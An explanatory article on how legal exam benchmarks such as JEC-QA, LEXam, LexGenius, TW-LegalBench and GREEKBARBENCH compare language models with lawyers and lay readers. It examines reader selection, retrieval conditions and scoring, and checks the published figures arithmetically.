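# Lawyers and lay readers as human baselines for legal exam benchmarks

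## How a legal exam becomes a reading test for machines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, on which researchers compare computer models. Some legal benchmarks take their questions from professional exams, the kind a person has to pass before working as a lawyer or a judge. A model's score on such a set is hard to interpret by itself, because 60 per cent may be poor or excellent depending on the questions. Researchers therefore often report a human baseline next to it: the accuracy of a stated group of people on the benchmark's questions. (Accuracy is the share of questions that a person or a model gets right.)

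A few legal benchmarks have two human baselines, one for people with legal training and one for people without. The main example is JEC-QA, a collection of 26,365 multiple-choice questions connected with China's national judicial exam. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested seven models on it, along with two groups of people, one in legal jobs and one with no legal experience. Both groups read the passages a search engine had found for the models. The researchers used the differences between lawyers, lay people and models to explain why the models failed.

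### Reading comprehension and retrieval

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a text given to the program. In *Towards the Machine Comprehension of Text*, Burges (2013) defined a machine as comprehending a passage if it can answer any question about the passage that most native speakers answer correctly, in words those speakers would accept and without irrelevant additions. This standard suits the material Burges had in mind, 660 short stories at the reading level of a seven-year-old, but it suits statutes less well. Many native speakers could read a paragraph on criminal liability and still get a question about it wrong, and it would be unclear whether they had misread the paragraph or lacked legal knowledge.

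*Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes tests in which a program copies a stretch of the text, writes an answer freely or picks from a list of options. Exam benchmarks mostly use lists of options. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) defines this format formally. Given a context C (the text), a question Q and a list of candidate answers A = {A₁, …, Aₙ}, the program has to learn a function F such that F(C, Q, A) = Aᵢ, where Aᵢ is the correct candidate. For legal benchmarks, the context is the difficult part because somebody has to decide which text the program gets.

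In many data sets, the builder chooses in advance which text the system will read. SQuAD, a large set of questions on Wikipedia, comes with the right paragraph attached to each question. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, thought this unrealistic, since a working system has to find its own text. Their program, DrQA, was given only the question. One component searched about five million Wikipedia articles by comparing words and word pairs, giving more weight to rarer ones, and returned the five best matches. A second component, a neural network, then looked for the answer in those articles. The two components are usually called the retriever and the reader, and *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* (2022) applies the same pair to systems that check factual claims.

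The retriever limits which questions the reader can answer. The five articles DrQA retrieved contained the words of the answer for 77.8 per cent of SQuAD questions, so the neural network could not find the answer to the other 22 per cent. The same limit applies to a person who gets only the search results. A test meets the *same-evidence condition* when people and models receive the same passages with each question. It offers *complete evidence* when the passages contain every rule needed to reach the answer. A test can meet the same-evidence condition without offering complete evidence.

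Test takers have no legal text at hand in a *closed-book* exam but can consult it in an *open-book* exam. A same-evidence test is an unusual open-book exam because a search program has already chosen the pages, and it may have chosen them badly.

### Why exam questions attract benchmark builders

Good questions are expensive to write, and examiners have already written many. In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) argued for using them. They collected 97,687 questions on 27,933 passages from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Teachers had written these questions to test whether pupils understood a text. Other data sets of the time took their questions from paid online workers or automatic procedures, and Lai and colleagues blamed the resulting noise for human accuracy of only 82 per cent on one set and 84 on another. Exam answer options also tend to be worded differently from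 the passage, so a program cannot succeed just by choosing the option that repeats a phrase from it.

Marking also takes little work, because exam questions come with an *answer key*, a list of official or published answers that researchers use to mark both people and models. On RACE, the ceiling for human readers was 95 per cent and the best model reached 43 per cent. But a key can pick up errors when it is copied into a data set. Lai and colleagues took the RACE questions from three free websites, one of which stored the answers as images. They ran two text-recognition programs over the images and dropped every answer where the programs disagreed.

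Law was especially short of data. COLIEE, a legal question-answering competition, offered about 500 yes/no questions, and Zhong and colleagues said JEC-QA was fifty times the size of the largest earlier dataset. Benchmark builders have kept using law exams. *LEXam* (2025) draws on 340 of them and includes questions on Swiss law.

Bar exam questions test what the candidate already knows, so unlike language exam questions, they don't come with a passage to read. To turn a bar exam into a reading test, a benchmark builder has to add a collection of legal texts and a way to search it.

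### The exam and the questions

China introduced the National Judicial Examination in 2001. Before then, courts and prosecutors' offices ran internal exams for their own staff, while the Ministry of Justice examined future practising lawyers (Ahl, 2006, *Advancing the Rule of Law through Education*). The new exam was required for all three professions. Zhong and colleagues put the pass rate at around 10 per cent a year. The ministry's own totals, reported in China Daily's *China sees 6.19 million sit national judicial exam over 16 years* (2018), give a somewhat higher rate, with about 890,000 passes, or one candidate in seven. A new qualification system replaced the exam in 2018.

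According to a candidate writing on Lawtee Blog (2010), the exam had four papers worth 150 points each, and the pass mark was 360 out of 600. The first three papers each had 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 50 had one right answer, 40 had several, and 10 were of a "variable" kind. The fourth paper required written answers. That makes 300 multiple-choice questions a year, or 2,700 over nine years. Zhong and colleagues report collecting exactly 2,700 from the 2009 to 2017 exams, so they seem to have included every multiple-choice question.

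Most of JEC-QA, though, comes from practice exercises. The builders took 30,371 of them from websites for exam candidates and added them to the 2,700 exam questions. Removing duplicates cut the total from 33,071 to 26,365, so official exam questions can make up at most about a tenth of the benchmark. Zhong and colleagues do not describe any check on the answers that came with the exercises. The conference version of the article, *JEC-QA* by Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2020), has the same total of 26,365.

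Every question has four options. The builders sorted the questions in two ways, by subject matter and by the number of right answers.

| | One right answer | Several right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | 4,603 | 5,158 | 9,761 |
| Case questions | 8,738 | 7,866 | 16,604 |
| All | 13,341 | 13,024 | 26,365 |

A *knowledge question* ("knowledge-driven" in the paper) asks about the meaning of a legal concept. One example asks which of a trademark, a star in the sky, gold teeth and fish in a pond counts as "property" in civil law, and the right answer is the fish. A *case question* ("case-analysis") asks how the law applies to a set of facts. In one example, Alice owes Bob 3,000 yuan and offers to pay with 10,000 yuan in counterfeit notes, and Bob accepts. According to the answer key, Alice's crime is selling counterfeit money rather than using it.

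The builders also labelled each question with the type or types of reasoning it requires. Word matching, where an option more or less repeats a sentence in the library, applies to 65.9 per cent of knowledge questions and 23.9 per cent of case questions. Multi-hop reasoning, which means chaining several logical steps, applies to 8.3 per cent of knowledge questions and 66.2 per cent of case questions. The other labels are understanding a legal concept, doing arithmetic and combining several paragraphs.

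One of their worked examples shows what a chain looks like. Alice and Bob bring more than 1.5 million yuan of counterfeit currency into China from abroad. One paragraph in the library sets three years in prison for transporting counterfeit money, and another sets seven years for smuggling it. Both descriptions fit the facts, so a reader who stopped there would tick both crimes. A third paragraph defines "motivational concurrence" as one act amounting to several crimes, and a fourth says the court should then convict for the more serious one. Smuggling carries the longer sentence, so it is the answer. The question doesn't mention concurrence, and a search by shared words could easily miss the last two paragraphs, which the answer depends on.

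### The library and the search

The library consists of the official counselling book for the exam, which covers 15 topics in 215 chapters, and 3,382 provisions of Chinese law. The builders converted the book to electronic form by hand because they did not trust automatic text recognition to do it. Together, the book and the provisions come to 79,433 paragraphs. Zhong and colleagues state that the library contains everything the exam requires.

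The search works in stages, starting with a classifier, a program that assigns labels. It predicts the question's topic, such as criminal or constitutional law. The builders trained and tested candidates on 10,008 labelled examples and chose BERT, a neural language model. BERT's top prediction was right 75.3 per cent of the time, and its top two included the right topic 88.6 per cent of the time. The builders kept two topics per question, but the right topic is still missing for about one question in nine.

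An off-the-shelf search engine, ElasticSearch, then looks for paragraphs separately for each option, since the four options of one question may involve quite different rules. It takes the six most relevant paragraphs from each of the two topics and six more from the legal provisions, which makes 18 per option. A question can therefore come with up to 72 paragraphs, or about 4,200 words if they are of average length for the library (about 58 words).

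The builders also tried different numbers of paragraphs from each source. On knowledge questions with one right answer, one of their models scored 30.1 per cent with one paragraph per source, 39.6 with six and 40.7 with twelve. Using 24 brought no further improvement, and they chose six as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

The next step depends on the model, because most of the seven came from other tasks and needed adapting, including SeaReader, which came from clinical medicine. A model designed for single paragraphs takes the question, one option and one paragraph at a time and turns them into a list of numbers. For each option, the program then keeps the largest value at every position across the 18 lists and converts the result into a score. Zhong and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the questions, roughly 5,270, for testing.

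### Scoring and chance

Scoring a question with one right answer is straightforward, and a blind guess among four options is correct 25 per cent of the time. A wrong choice, an extra choice or a blank earned no points on the first paper of the real 2017 exam, according to the instructions in an exam-preparation site's copy, *2017 年国家司法考试真题及答案解析（卷一）* (2021).

For questions with several right answers, JEC-QA uses *exact-set scoring*, which counts an answer as right only if the person or model chooses exactly the correct options. Four options allow 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations, excluding the empty one. On the full mix of questions, models had to score all 15 and pick the best. A random guess among them has a 1 in 15 chance of being right, or 6.7 per cent.

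That floor depends on what the guesser knows. About half the questions in JEC-QA have a single right answer, so a program that always picks one option at random would score about 13 per cent overall, nearly twice the score of a program that guesses among all 15 possible sets of answers. Someone who knows that a question has at least two right answers has only 11 sets to choose from. Candidates sitting the exam know which questions have a single right answer, because the paper groups them under a heading.

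Exact-set scoring also penalises partial understanding heavily. Suppose a reader judges each of the four options separately and has a 90 per cent chance of being right on each. The chance of getting all four right is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance on each, it falls to 41 per cent.

Zhong and colleagues give an example that most models got wrong by selecting too many options. Bob, born on 27 February 1987, steals cash and a laptop on 27 February 2003 and kills a witness while escaping. The options are robbery, theft, intentional homicide and no crime at all. Under the rules in the retrieved paragraphs, a person under 16 does not commit robbery or theft, and a person reaches a given age only on the day after the birthday. Bob is therefore still 15, so the only correct answer is intentional homicide. Most of the models chose all four options, even though "no crime" contradicts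 the other three, and received no credit because exact-set scoring requires selecting only the correct options.

### The human test

Zhong and colleagues tested skilled humans, defined as people in legal professions, and unskilled humans, defined as people without legal experience. Both groups "read the same paragraphs fetched by the search strategy as models do."

A *skilled reader* is a person with legal training or a legal job who answers the questions, and an *unskilled reader*, or lay reader, is one without legal experience. Studies define skill differently, and JEC-QA defines it by job.

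Zhong and colleagues do not say how many people were in each group or how many questions they answered. They also do not say how they found the readers, how long the readers had, whether the readers were paid or what instructions they got. So it is unknown whether the readers knew how many options to tick, or whether they worked through all 72 paragraphs.

The percentages strongly suggest the number of answers. For the unskilled readers, 71.11 per cent on knowledge questions is 32 right out of 45, and 58.00 per cent on case questions is 29 out of 50. The total is 61 out of 95, or 64.21 per cent, which matches the overall figure that Zhong and colleagues report. The skilled readers' results fit 55 out of 71 and 61 out of 72, and the total of 116 out of 143 also matches their overall figure. These are the smallest whole numbers that work. Multiples of them would work too, and the percentages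 don't show whether one person gave the answers or ten did.

| Accuracy, all questions, exact-set scoring (%) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled readers | 71.11 | 58.00 | 64.21 |
| Skilled readers | 77.46 | 84.72 | 81.12 |
| Best 2019 model overall (Multi-Matching) | 23.63 | 29.06 | 28.63 |

The discussion below uses two differences from this table. The *lay-model gap* is the unskilled readers' accuracy minus the model's, and the *expertise gap* is the skilled readers' accuracy minus the unskilled readers'. Across all questions, the lay-model gap is 35.58 percentage points and the expertise gap is 16.91. The expertise gap is much larger on case questions (26.72 points) than on knowledge questions (6.35 points). Lay readers scored lower on case questions than on knowledge questions, while lawyers and the model scored higher.

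On questions with a single right answer, unskilled readers scored 70.00 per cent and skilled readers 84.06 per cent. Co-matching, the strongest model on these questions, scored 46.47 per cent. Its score fell to 26.06 per cent when the test also included questions with several right answers, while unskilled readers lost only six points and skilled readers three.

The human figures come from this one test. The same group tested more models the next year in *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), but copied the human results from the original article. The 2020 paper also gives the size of JEC-QA as 28,641 questions, without explaining the difference from 26,365.

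The model's score of 28.63 per cent is out of date, since the best model in *LegalOne* (2026) averages 65.34 on JEC-QA. Zhong and colleagues' interpretation of the gaps in their results is still relevant. They attributed the gap between lay readers and models mainly to the models' weak reasoning, since the lay readers had the same passages and no advanced knowledge of law. They attributed the expertise gap on case questions mainly to the quality of retrieval, since the search found all the relevant paragraphs for only about 46 per cent of the questions they checked.

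## Who counts as a skilled or an unskilled reader

JEC-QA's skilled readers had legal jobs, and its unskilled readers had no legal experience. Both descriptions are broad. A judge, a tax lawyer and a graduate who passed the exam last month would all count as skilled but would probably score differently on the same questions.

The choice of people matters because each gap is one score subtracted from another. If JEC-QA's lay readers had scored ten points higher on case questions, and the model's and lawyers' scores had not changed, the lay-model gap would have grown by ten points and the expertise gap would have shrunk from 26.72 points to 16.72.

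### What "skilled" can mean

Five kinds of people could plausibly serve as skilled readers, and one person can belong to several of them. A *law student* has studied some of the subjects on the exam. A *recent exam passer* has revised all of them within the past few months. A *practising lawyer* uses a few areas of law every week and may not have thought about the rest for years. A *specialist* works or teaches in the field a particular question covers. A *top candidate* has scored near the top of the exam, regardless of their later job.

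People who recently passed the bar exam have an advantage on exam questions that has little to do with legal work. Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue that the conventional US bar exam favours candidates who can pay for commercial courses and study full-time for eight to ten weeks, and that a two-day written exam cannot test whether someone can counsel clients, investigate facts or research an unfamiliar issue. A lawyer who has drafted leases for fifteen years may be far better at those tasks than a new graduate and still score lower on a question about criminal procedure, though the lawyer would probably score higher on one about leases.

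A licence to practise is also weak evidence of a high score, since 60 per cent of the points was enough to pass China's national exam. JEC-QA defined skill by job, so a skilled reader might never have taken the exam, as with a judge appointed in the 1990s, before the exam existed.

### One score, several percentiles

The argument over GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. When OpenAI released the language model in 2023, it placed GPT-4 around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share, above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. The ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* attributes the result to the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, who had GPT-4 take every section of the July 2022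 exam.

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower. Fast Company Middle East notes that bar examiners do not release percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from other score data. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that GPT-4's reported percentile of about 90 depends on data from February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and these repeaters score well below candidates in general. Tech Brew (2024) reports that Martínez's estimate drops to the 69th percentile when GPT-4 is compared with July candidates, and drops further when repeaters are excluded.

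| Comparison group for GPT-4's score | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | near the 90th percentile | – |
| July candidates | 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |

According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez told a legal education course that first-time takers were the most accurate comparison for GPT-4. If the aim was to compare it with an actual lawyer, Martínez said, the right group was the people who passed.

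GPT-4's percentile must be lower among people who passed, because everyone who failed scored below GPT-4. Suppose 62 of every 100 first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and, as a round number, 25 failed. GPT-4 then outscored 37 of the 75 who passed, or 49 per cent. On these assumptions, GPT-4 outscored nearly nine in ten February candidates and about half of new lawyers with the same score.

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion when a draft put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile. A percentile depends by arithmetic on the comparison group, and it still would if every figure in the table moved by a few points, though the exact estimates may well be open to argument. A benchmark that compares a model with "bar candidates" therefore has to specify the sitting and whether repeaters are included.

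### The same essays, marked for two careers

Taiwan has an even cleaner example, because future lawyers and future judges there answer the same essay questions. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 models with the real results of candidates from 2021 to 2024. The two exams weight the subjects differently, with 900 points available in the lawyers' exam and 800 in the exam for judges and prosecutors.

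The cutoffs differ much more. A future lawyer has to score more than 400 points and finish in the top third of those who reach the essay stage. The judges' and prosecutors' exam passes 1.2 times as many people as the state will recruit, or roughly the top 5 to 10 per cent of those sitting the essays. Over the whole process, about 11 per cent of candidates qualify as lawyers and 1 to 2 per cent as judges or prosecutors.

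Five models reached the lawyers' cutoff. The best three (Qwen3-235B, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2) came close to the average score of admitted candidates. No model reached the cutoff for judges and prosecutors, where the top 3 per cent of candidates beat Qwen3-235B by more than 100 points. Everyone above either cutoff is a skilled reader by any ordinary standard, so the same models could be described as matching skilled readers or falling well short of them, depending on which career is used for comparison.

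Real candidates outnumber a recruited panel and have a stronger reason to try hard. But their published results rarely match the questions the models answered, a problem Chen and colleagues had twice.

Both Taiwanese exams include a Chinese composition, which the models did not write. To adjust for this, the researchers subtracted the average composition score of candidates at each rank from the total score at that rank. This lowers the lawyers' cutoff from 400 points to about 350. The approximation is reasonable, but candidates would rank differently on the law papers alone, and some people passed because they write well.

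The benchmark's 16,493 multiple-choice questions were even harder to compare with human performance. They come from exams for 18 professions, and the examining ministry publishes only a weighted total for each profession, which combines law with English, essay writing and other subjects. Averaging the admission cutoffs gives a very rough requirement of 70 to 80 per cent. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 81.0 per cent correctly, but the successful candidates' scores on the legal questions alone are unknown.

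Human examiners marked the candidates' essays, while two of the tested models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked the models' essays, including their own. They labelled each point in the official marking scheme as correct, partly correct, wrong or missing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. They think the essay results mainly show whether models cover the reasoning that examiners look for, and cannot settle whether a model would beat law graduates if human examiners marked both. The same caution applies to the claim that five models "passed".

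### A student and a jurist in Switzerland

The Swiss benchmark *LEXam* had people answer some of its open questions, which require a written argument, but did not compare the people directly with models because it considered that comparison inappropriate.

One reason was that law students' answers differ from models', because students work against the clock and learn to write concisely, while models have no time limit. The researchers had also designed the automatic marker's instructions for answers written by models, and human experts agreed less with its marks when people had written the answers. New instructions for human answers would have solved that problem, but people and models would then have faced different standards.

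The other reason is that no student takes all 116 law courses that LEXam covers, so a representative sample of questions would test each student on subjects they had never studied. The same objection applies to any broad legal benchmark, with or without essays. Practising lawyers who answer a mixed set of questions do so largely as non-specialists, because most of them get questions outside their own field.

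Even experts can disagree considerably about how to mark a written legal answer. Three Swiss jurists who had completed or were pursuing doctoral-level training marked the same 50 model answers for LEXam on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, two jurists' marks for the same answer differed by almost two points.

LEXam reports a small human test on multiple-choice questions. A bachelor's-level law student and a doctoral-level jurist each answered 30 four-option questions on Swiss law. The student got 18 right (60 per cent) and the jurist 24 (80 per cent). Random guessing would get about seven or eight right.

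In LEXam, the jurist scored 20 points higher than the student, although both had legal training. JEC-QA's overall expertise gap was smaller, at 16.91 points. The exams and conditions differed, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable, but a label that covers both the student and the jurist is clearly too broad. LEXam presents its result as a preliminary indication that legal training substantially improves performance. With one person at each level, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from training rather than from the individuals. Based on the jurist's score, the researchers also suggested that advanced expertise beats the reasoning models of the time on these questions, and the human baseline would have been 20 points lower if they had tested only the student.

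### Six "legal professionals" in China

In *LexGenius*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a larger panel but described it in less detail. Their benchmark has 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law that test 20 abilities, such as interpreting a provision or analysing a case. The questions came from recent exams and court cases. A language model rewrote some and generated others, and nine master's students in law reviewed them.

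Six legal professionals averaged 87.78 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the 12 models tested, averaged 64.59 per cent. Eight of the models were small, with at most nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The paper also calls the professionals "human experts", but it doesn't give their jobs, qualifications or fields of law, or the number of questions each of them answered. They could be judges, company lawyers or lecturers.

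All 20 human scores, one for each ability, match whole numbers of right answers out of 135. The lowest, 79.26 per cent, is 107 out of 135, and no smaller total gives that percentage. The panel therefore probably gave 135 answers per ability, or 2,700 altogether. Because 135 is not divisible by six, the six people probably did not all answer the same number of questions for each ability. For instance, three people could have answered 45 questions each. If all six had answered 45, there would have been 270 answers per ability, and about half of the scores should have been odd numbers out of 270, but none is.

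Each ability is tested with 419 questions on average, so the panel probably saw only some of the questions that the models answered. Whether those were a random sample is unknown.

Scores also differed widely between areas, which the average doesn't show. On combining rules from different fields of law, the professionals scored 88.89 per cent and no model reached 39. On how court procedure varies between jurisdictions, the professionals had their lowest score, 79.26 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.20. It would help to know whether anyone on the panel had worked with procedure outside their own jurisdiction. If nobody had, the professionals were closer to well-educated lay readers on those questions, and the model's small lead is not evidence that it would beat a specialist.

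### What "unskilled" can mean

"Without legal experience" describes nearly everyone except lawyers, from an engineer with a doctorate to a person who left school at 16. Besides legal training, many things could affect how these people do on a legal exam with passages supplied, including general education, reading ability, test-taking skill, motivation, and any law they have picked up in everyday life.

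Education and reading ability matter because legal prose is hard to read, and a JEC-QA question can come with 72 paragraphs of it. People who read dense documents for a living should be better at finding the two or three relevant paragraphs, even if they don't normally read legal ones. A lay group of university researchers would therefore set a high baseline and be a poor guide to how the general public would do.

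Test-taking skill can raise a reader's score even without legal knowledge. In the JEC-QA question about Bob, the 15-year-old thief, a practised test taker notices that "no crime" cannot be combined with robbery, theft or homicide. That leaves eight possible answers instead of 15, made up of "no crime" alone and the seven combinations of one or more offences. The chance of guessing correctly rises from 6.7 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

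The baseline also depends on effort, since tired or badly paid readers may answer less carefully. A JEC-QA question can come with about 4,200 words of passages, which take 17 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. If every question came with the full set, 95 answers from the lay readers would have required nearly 27 hours of reading. They may have read everything, skimmed, or given up on the passages and chosen the answers that seemed fair. We can't tell which without knowing the time limit or the pay.

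Everyday legal knowledge is the hardest of the five to rule out. Landlords know some housing law. Bank clerks have probably had some training about counterfeit notes, which appear in two of JEC-QA's published examples. Taiwan examines police officers and civil servants on law, and TW-LegalBench includes questions from those exams. A police officer who has passed one of these exams is not a lawyer, but it would be strange to call that officer a lay reader on a question about theft.

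Most of these differences affect the lay-model gap. Lay readers who are highly educated, test-wise and well paid raise the human score and make a model look worse, while bored readers who skim make the same model look better. The expertise gap between lawyers and lay readers narrows in the first case and widens in the second, so a reader of the results could easily mistake a difference in recruitment for an effect of legal training.

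### What a benchmark has to state about its readers

The description of a group of readers should be detailed enough for another team to recruit a similar group. "Six legal professionals" is too vague, but "six criminal lawyers in practice for five to ten years, each answering the same 50 questions on criminal law" would be enough.

A description of skilled readers should give their qualification and when they obtained it, their present work, their field, and the jurisdiction they trained in. It should also say whether they have taken the exam in question and, if possible, what they scored. An official score is especially helpful because it places a small panel on the same scale as thousands of real candidates, and so distinguishes a reader who only just passed from one in the top 3 per cent. Where the baseline consists of candidates' results, the description must give the sitting, how repeaters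 were treated, the cutoff, and any parts of the exam that the benchmark left out.

Researchers should describe lay readers at least as fully as lawyers, although they usually say less about them. Education, occupation and first language all affect lay readers' scores, as does any law course, legal dispute or job involving legal rules. Researchers should also report how they recruited these readers, because colleagues, students and paid online workers are likely to differ in most of these respects.

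Some details are necessary for both groups:

- how many people took part, how many questions each answered, and how the researchers chose those questions;
- each person's score as well as the average, without which nobody can work out a margin of error or see whether one strong reader carried the group;
- the time limit, the pay and the instructions, including whether readers knew how many options to tick;
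- who marked the answers, if the questions were open, and whether the same marker and instructions applied to the models.

Researchers can describe their participants' legal training without running a larger study. The LEXam test had only two human participants, but readers can tell that one was a bachelor's student, the other was a doctoral-level jurist, and both answered 30 questions on Swiss law. The LexGenius panel was three times as large, but its average is harder to use. When researchers can recruit only students, they can call the result a student baseline and avoid the word "expert".

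## What it means to give people and models the same evidence

A score on a legal exam depends on who takes it and what they can look up. JEC-QA gave its lawyers, lay people and models the same evidence by showing them all the same search results. Other "open-book" tests can give people and models quite different material. The possible arrangements differ mainly in who chooses the text.

| Arrangement | What the reader has | Who chooses the text |
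|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Nobody |
| Free search | A whole library or set of legal codes | The reader |
| Retrieved passages | The results of an automatic search | A program that does not know the answer |
| Correct passage | A passage that supports the right answer | Someone who knows the answer |
| Whole chapters | Every chapter that contains a needed rule | Someone who knows the answer |

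Any of the last three arrangements gives people and models the same evidence if both get identical text. Free search usually doesn't, because two readers who start with the same library will probably read different pages.

The arrangement also determines which skills the score measures. A closed-book reader has to remember the rule, and a reader with free search has to find it. If a program retrieves the passages, the reader doesn't have to search but has to work from the program's results, including its mistakes. A reader given the correct passage only has to apply the rule. A reader given whole chapters also has to do a small search, among articles that are all on roughly the right subject.

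### A Greek exam with the right chapters open

Law graduates in Greece must pass a bar exam before they can practise, and they may consult the legal codes while they write. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) turned 65 of the exam papers into *GREEKBARBENCH*, a benchmark of 310 questions. The codes consist of 25 documents with more than 16,000 articles, and the suggested solutions cite about three articles per question. Candidates search the codes freely, typically by reading the facts, working out the legal issue and then looking for the article in the relevant chapter.

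Chlapanis and colleagues decided against giving models a search program to find the relevant legal articles, for three reasons. Candidates have no such program in the exam, so comparing their scores with the models' would be problematic. Search programs also make mistakes, and even a long list of results might omit an article needed for the answer. Finally, a proper test would have to cover several search programs and several lengths of list, which would make it slow to add new models.

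JEC-QA avoided the first problem by giving people the search results too, but this required a new human test. The Greek researchers wanted to use the scores of real candidates, who had never seen any search results.

They supplied whole chapters instead. A program collected every article the solutions cited for any question about a case, found the chapters containing those articles, and gave the model their full text. The average was about 62,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), ranging from 29,000 in commercial law to 87,000 in civil law. The model therefore had all the articles it needed, along with many similar ones it didn't need.

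The candidates and the models could both consult legal texts, but only the models were given the relevant parts. Citations were still the weakest part of the models' answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, averaged 8.3 out of 10 for its grasp of the facts and 7.3 for its use of legal articles.

| Average score out of 10 | Civil law | Commercial law | All five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate | 6.80 | 8.70 | 7.78 |
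| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.53 | 8.27 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.44 | 8.27 | 8.32 |
| Candidate at the 95th percentile | 9.00 | 10.00 | 8.87 |

The two best models beat the average candidate overall but not the top 5 per cent. The paper calls the candidates "experts", although they were graduates trying to enter the profession. It is hard to tell how much the preselected chapters helped the models. The candidates did best in commercial law, where 4,177 articles are spread over eight codes, and worst in civil law, which has 3,264 articles in two codes. This suggests that searching the codes was not their main difficulty.

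The comparison is also uncertain because the official exam committee marked the candidates, while a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, marked the models. When two Greek lawyers marked five models on the 2024 papers, the best scored 7.55 and all five fell below the average candidate. Neither Gemini 2.5 Flash nor GPT-4.1 was among the five, so the lawyers' marks don't directly contradict the table. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the human figures as "illustrative baselines" and warn against treating them as a rigorous head-to-head comparison.

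### The correct passage in a US bar exam

The effect of the supplied text is easier to see when the same model answers the same questions with different passages. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* with Bar Exam QA, a set of about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from past US bar exams and a commercial preparation book. A search program picks from 856,835 passages, most of them from court decisions and a legal encyclopedia. For each question, the researchers treat one passage as correct.

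For the past exams, a law student who could see the right answer looked for a court decision that stated the relevant rule. The student consulted study guides, searched a legal database and read through the results. For the preparation book, the researchers used the explanation in the answer key.

An answer-key explanation can give away the answer as well as the rule. In one published example, a private school that receives state money fires a teacher, who sues for a violation of constitutional rights. The "correct passage" first gives the rule that the constitutional guarantee of due process does not cover purely private conduct. It then applies the rule to this school and concludes that neither the state licence nor the state funds amount to significant state involvement in its staffing. The right option says nearly the same thing in other words. A lay reader could probably choose it without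 doing any legal analysis, since the passage already contains it.

The researchers also built a second benchmark, with yes/no questions on housing law in different US states. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

| Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini (%) | Bar exam, four options | Housing law, yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 49.73 | 48.18 |
| Retrieved passage | 50.23 | 71.71 |
| Correct passage | 62.76 | 77.98 |

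On housing law, the search gave the model most of the benefit of having the correct passage. On the bar exam, it gave almost none, because the questions describe particular people and events and share few words with the general rule that decides the case. A standard word-matching search placed the correct passage among its first ten results for only 5 per cent of questions, and a neural search did so for 7 per cent. These figures somewhat understate how often the searches found a useful passage, since courts restate the same rule in many decisions and another passage might have worked just as well. But the model's accuracy rose by only half a point, so the search probably didn't find good substitutes often.

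If a researcher gave lay readers the correct passages but gave GPT-4o-mini retrieved ones, the model would have a disadvantage of more than 12 points, which could easily be mistaken for weak reasoning. Giving both the same passages prevents this mistake, but the passages that people and models shared in JEC-QA were often incomplete.

### How often JEC-QA's search missed a rule

Zhong and colleagues checked their search by hand on a random sample of 377 questions. For each question, they recorded whether the search had found all, some or none of the relevant paragraphs.

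| Result of the search (% of questions) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| All relevant paragraphs found | 59.55 | 38.76 | 45.69 |
| Some missing | 28.09 | 39.61 | 35.77 |
| None found | 12.36 | 21.63 | 18.54 |

By this standard, fewer than half the questions came with complete evidence. The search did best on questions that need only word matching, finding all the evidence for 62 per cent of them, compared with 39 per cent of questions that need several steps of reasoning.

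The paper's sample size of 377 questions must be wrong, or the researchers counted some questions more than once. No whole number of questions out of 377 gives 45.69 per cent, because 172 is 45.62 per cent and 173 is 45.89 per cent. All nine percentages fit a total of 534, with 178 knowledge questions and 356 case questions. With either total, the overall share of questions with complete evidence has a margin of error of four or five points.

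These shares put a lower limit on how well people must have done without complete evidence. Let *c* be the share of questions with complete evidence, *p* the readers' accuracy on those questions, and *q* their accuracy on the rest. Their overall accuracy *A* is then

A = c·p + (1 − c)·q.

The lowest possible *q* comes from assuming that the readers got every complete-evidence question right, so that *p* = 1. This gives

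q ≥ (A − c) / (1 − c).

For the unskilled readers, *A* is 64.21 per cent. Complete-evidence questions can account for at most 45.69 points, so at least 18.52 points must come from the other 54.31 per cent of questions. The unskilled readers must therefore have answered at least 34 per cent of those correctly. The same calculation gives a minimum of 65 per cent for the skilled readers.

| Minimum accuracy without complete evidence (%) | Knowledge questions | Case questions | All |
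|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled readers | 28.6 | 31.4 | 34.1 |
| Skilled readers | 44.3 | 75.0 | 65.2 |

The overall figure for unskilled readers is higher than both of the figures it combines because the search check contained two case questions for every knowledge question, while the readers seem to have answered the two types in nearly equal numbers. Adjusting the check to match the readers' mix of questions lowers the overall minimums to about 30 per cent for unskilled readers and 63 per cent for skilled ones.

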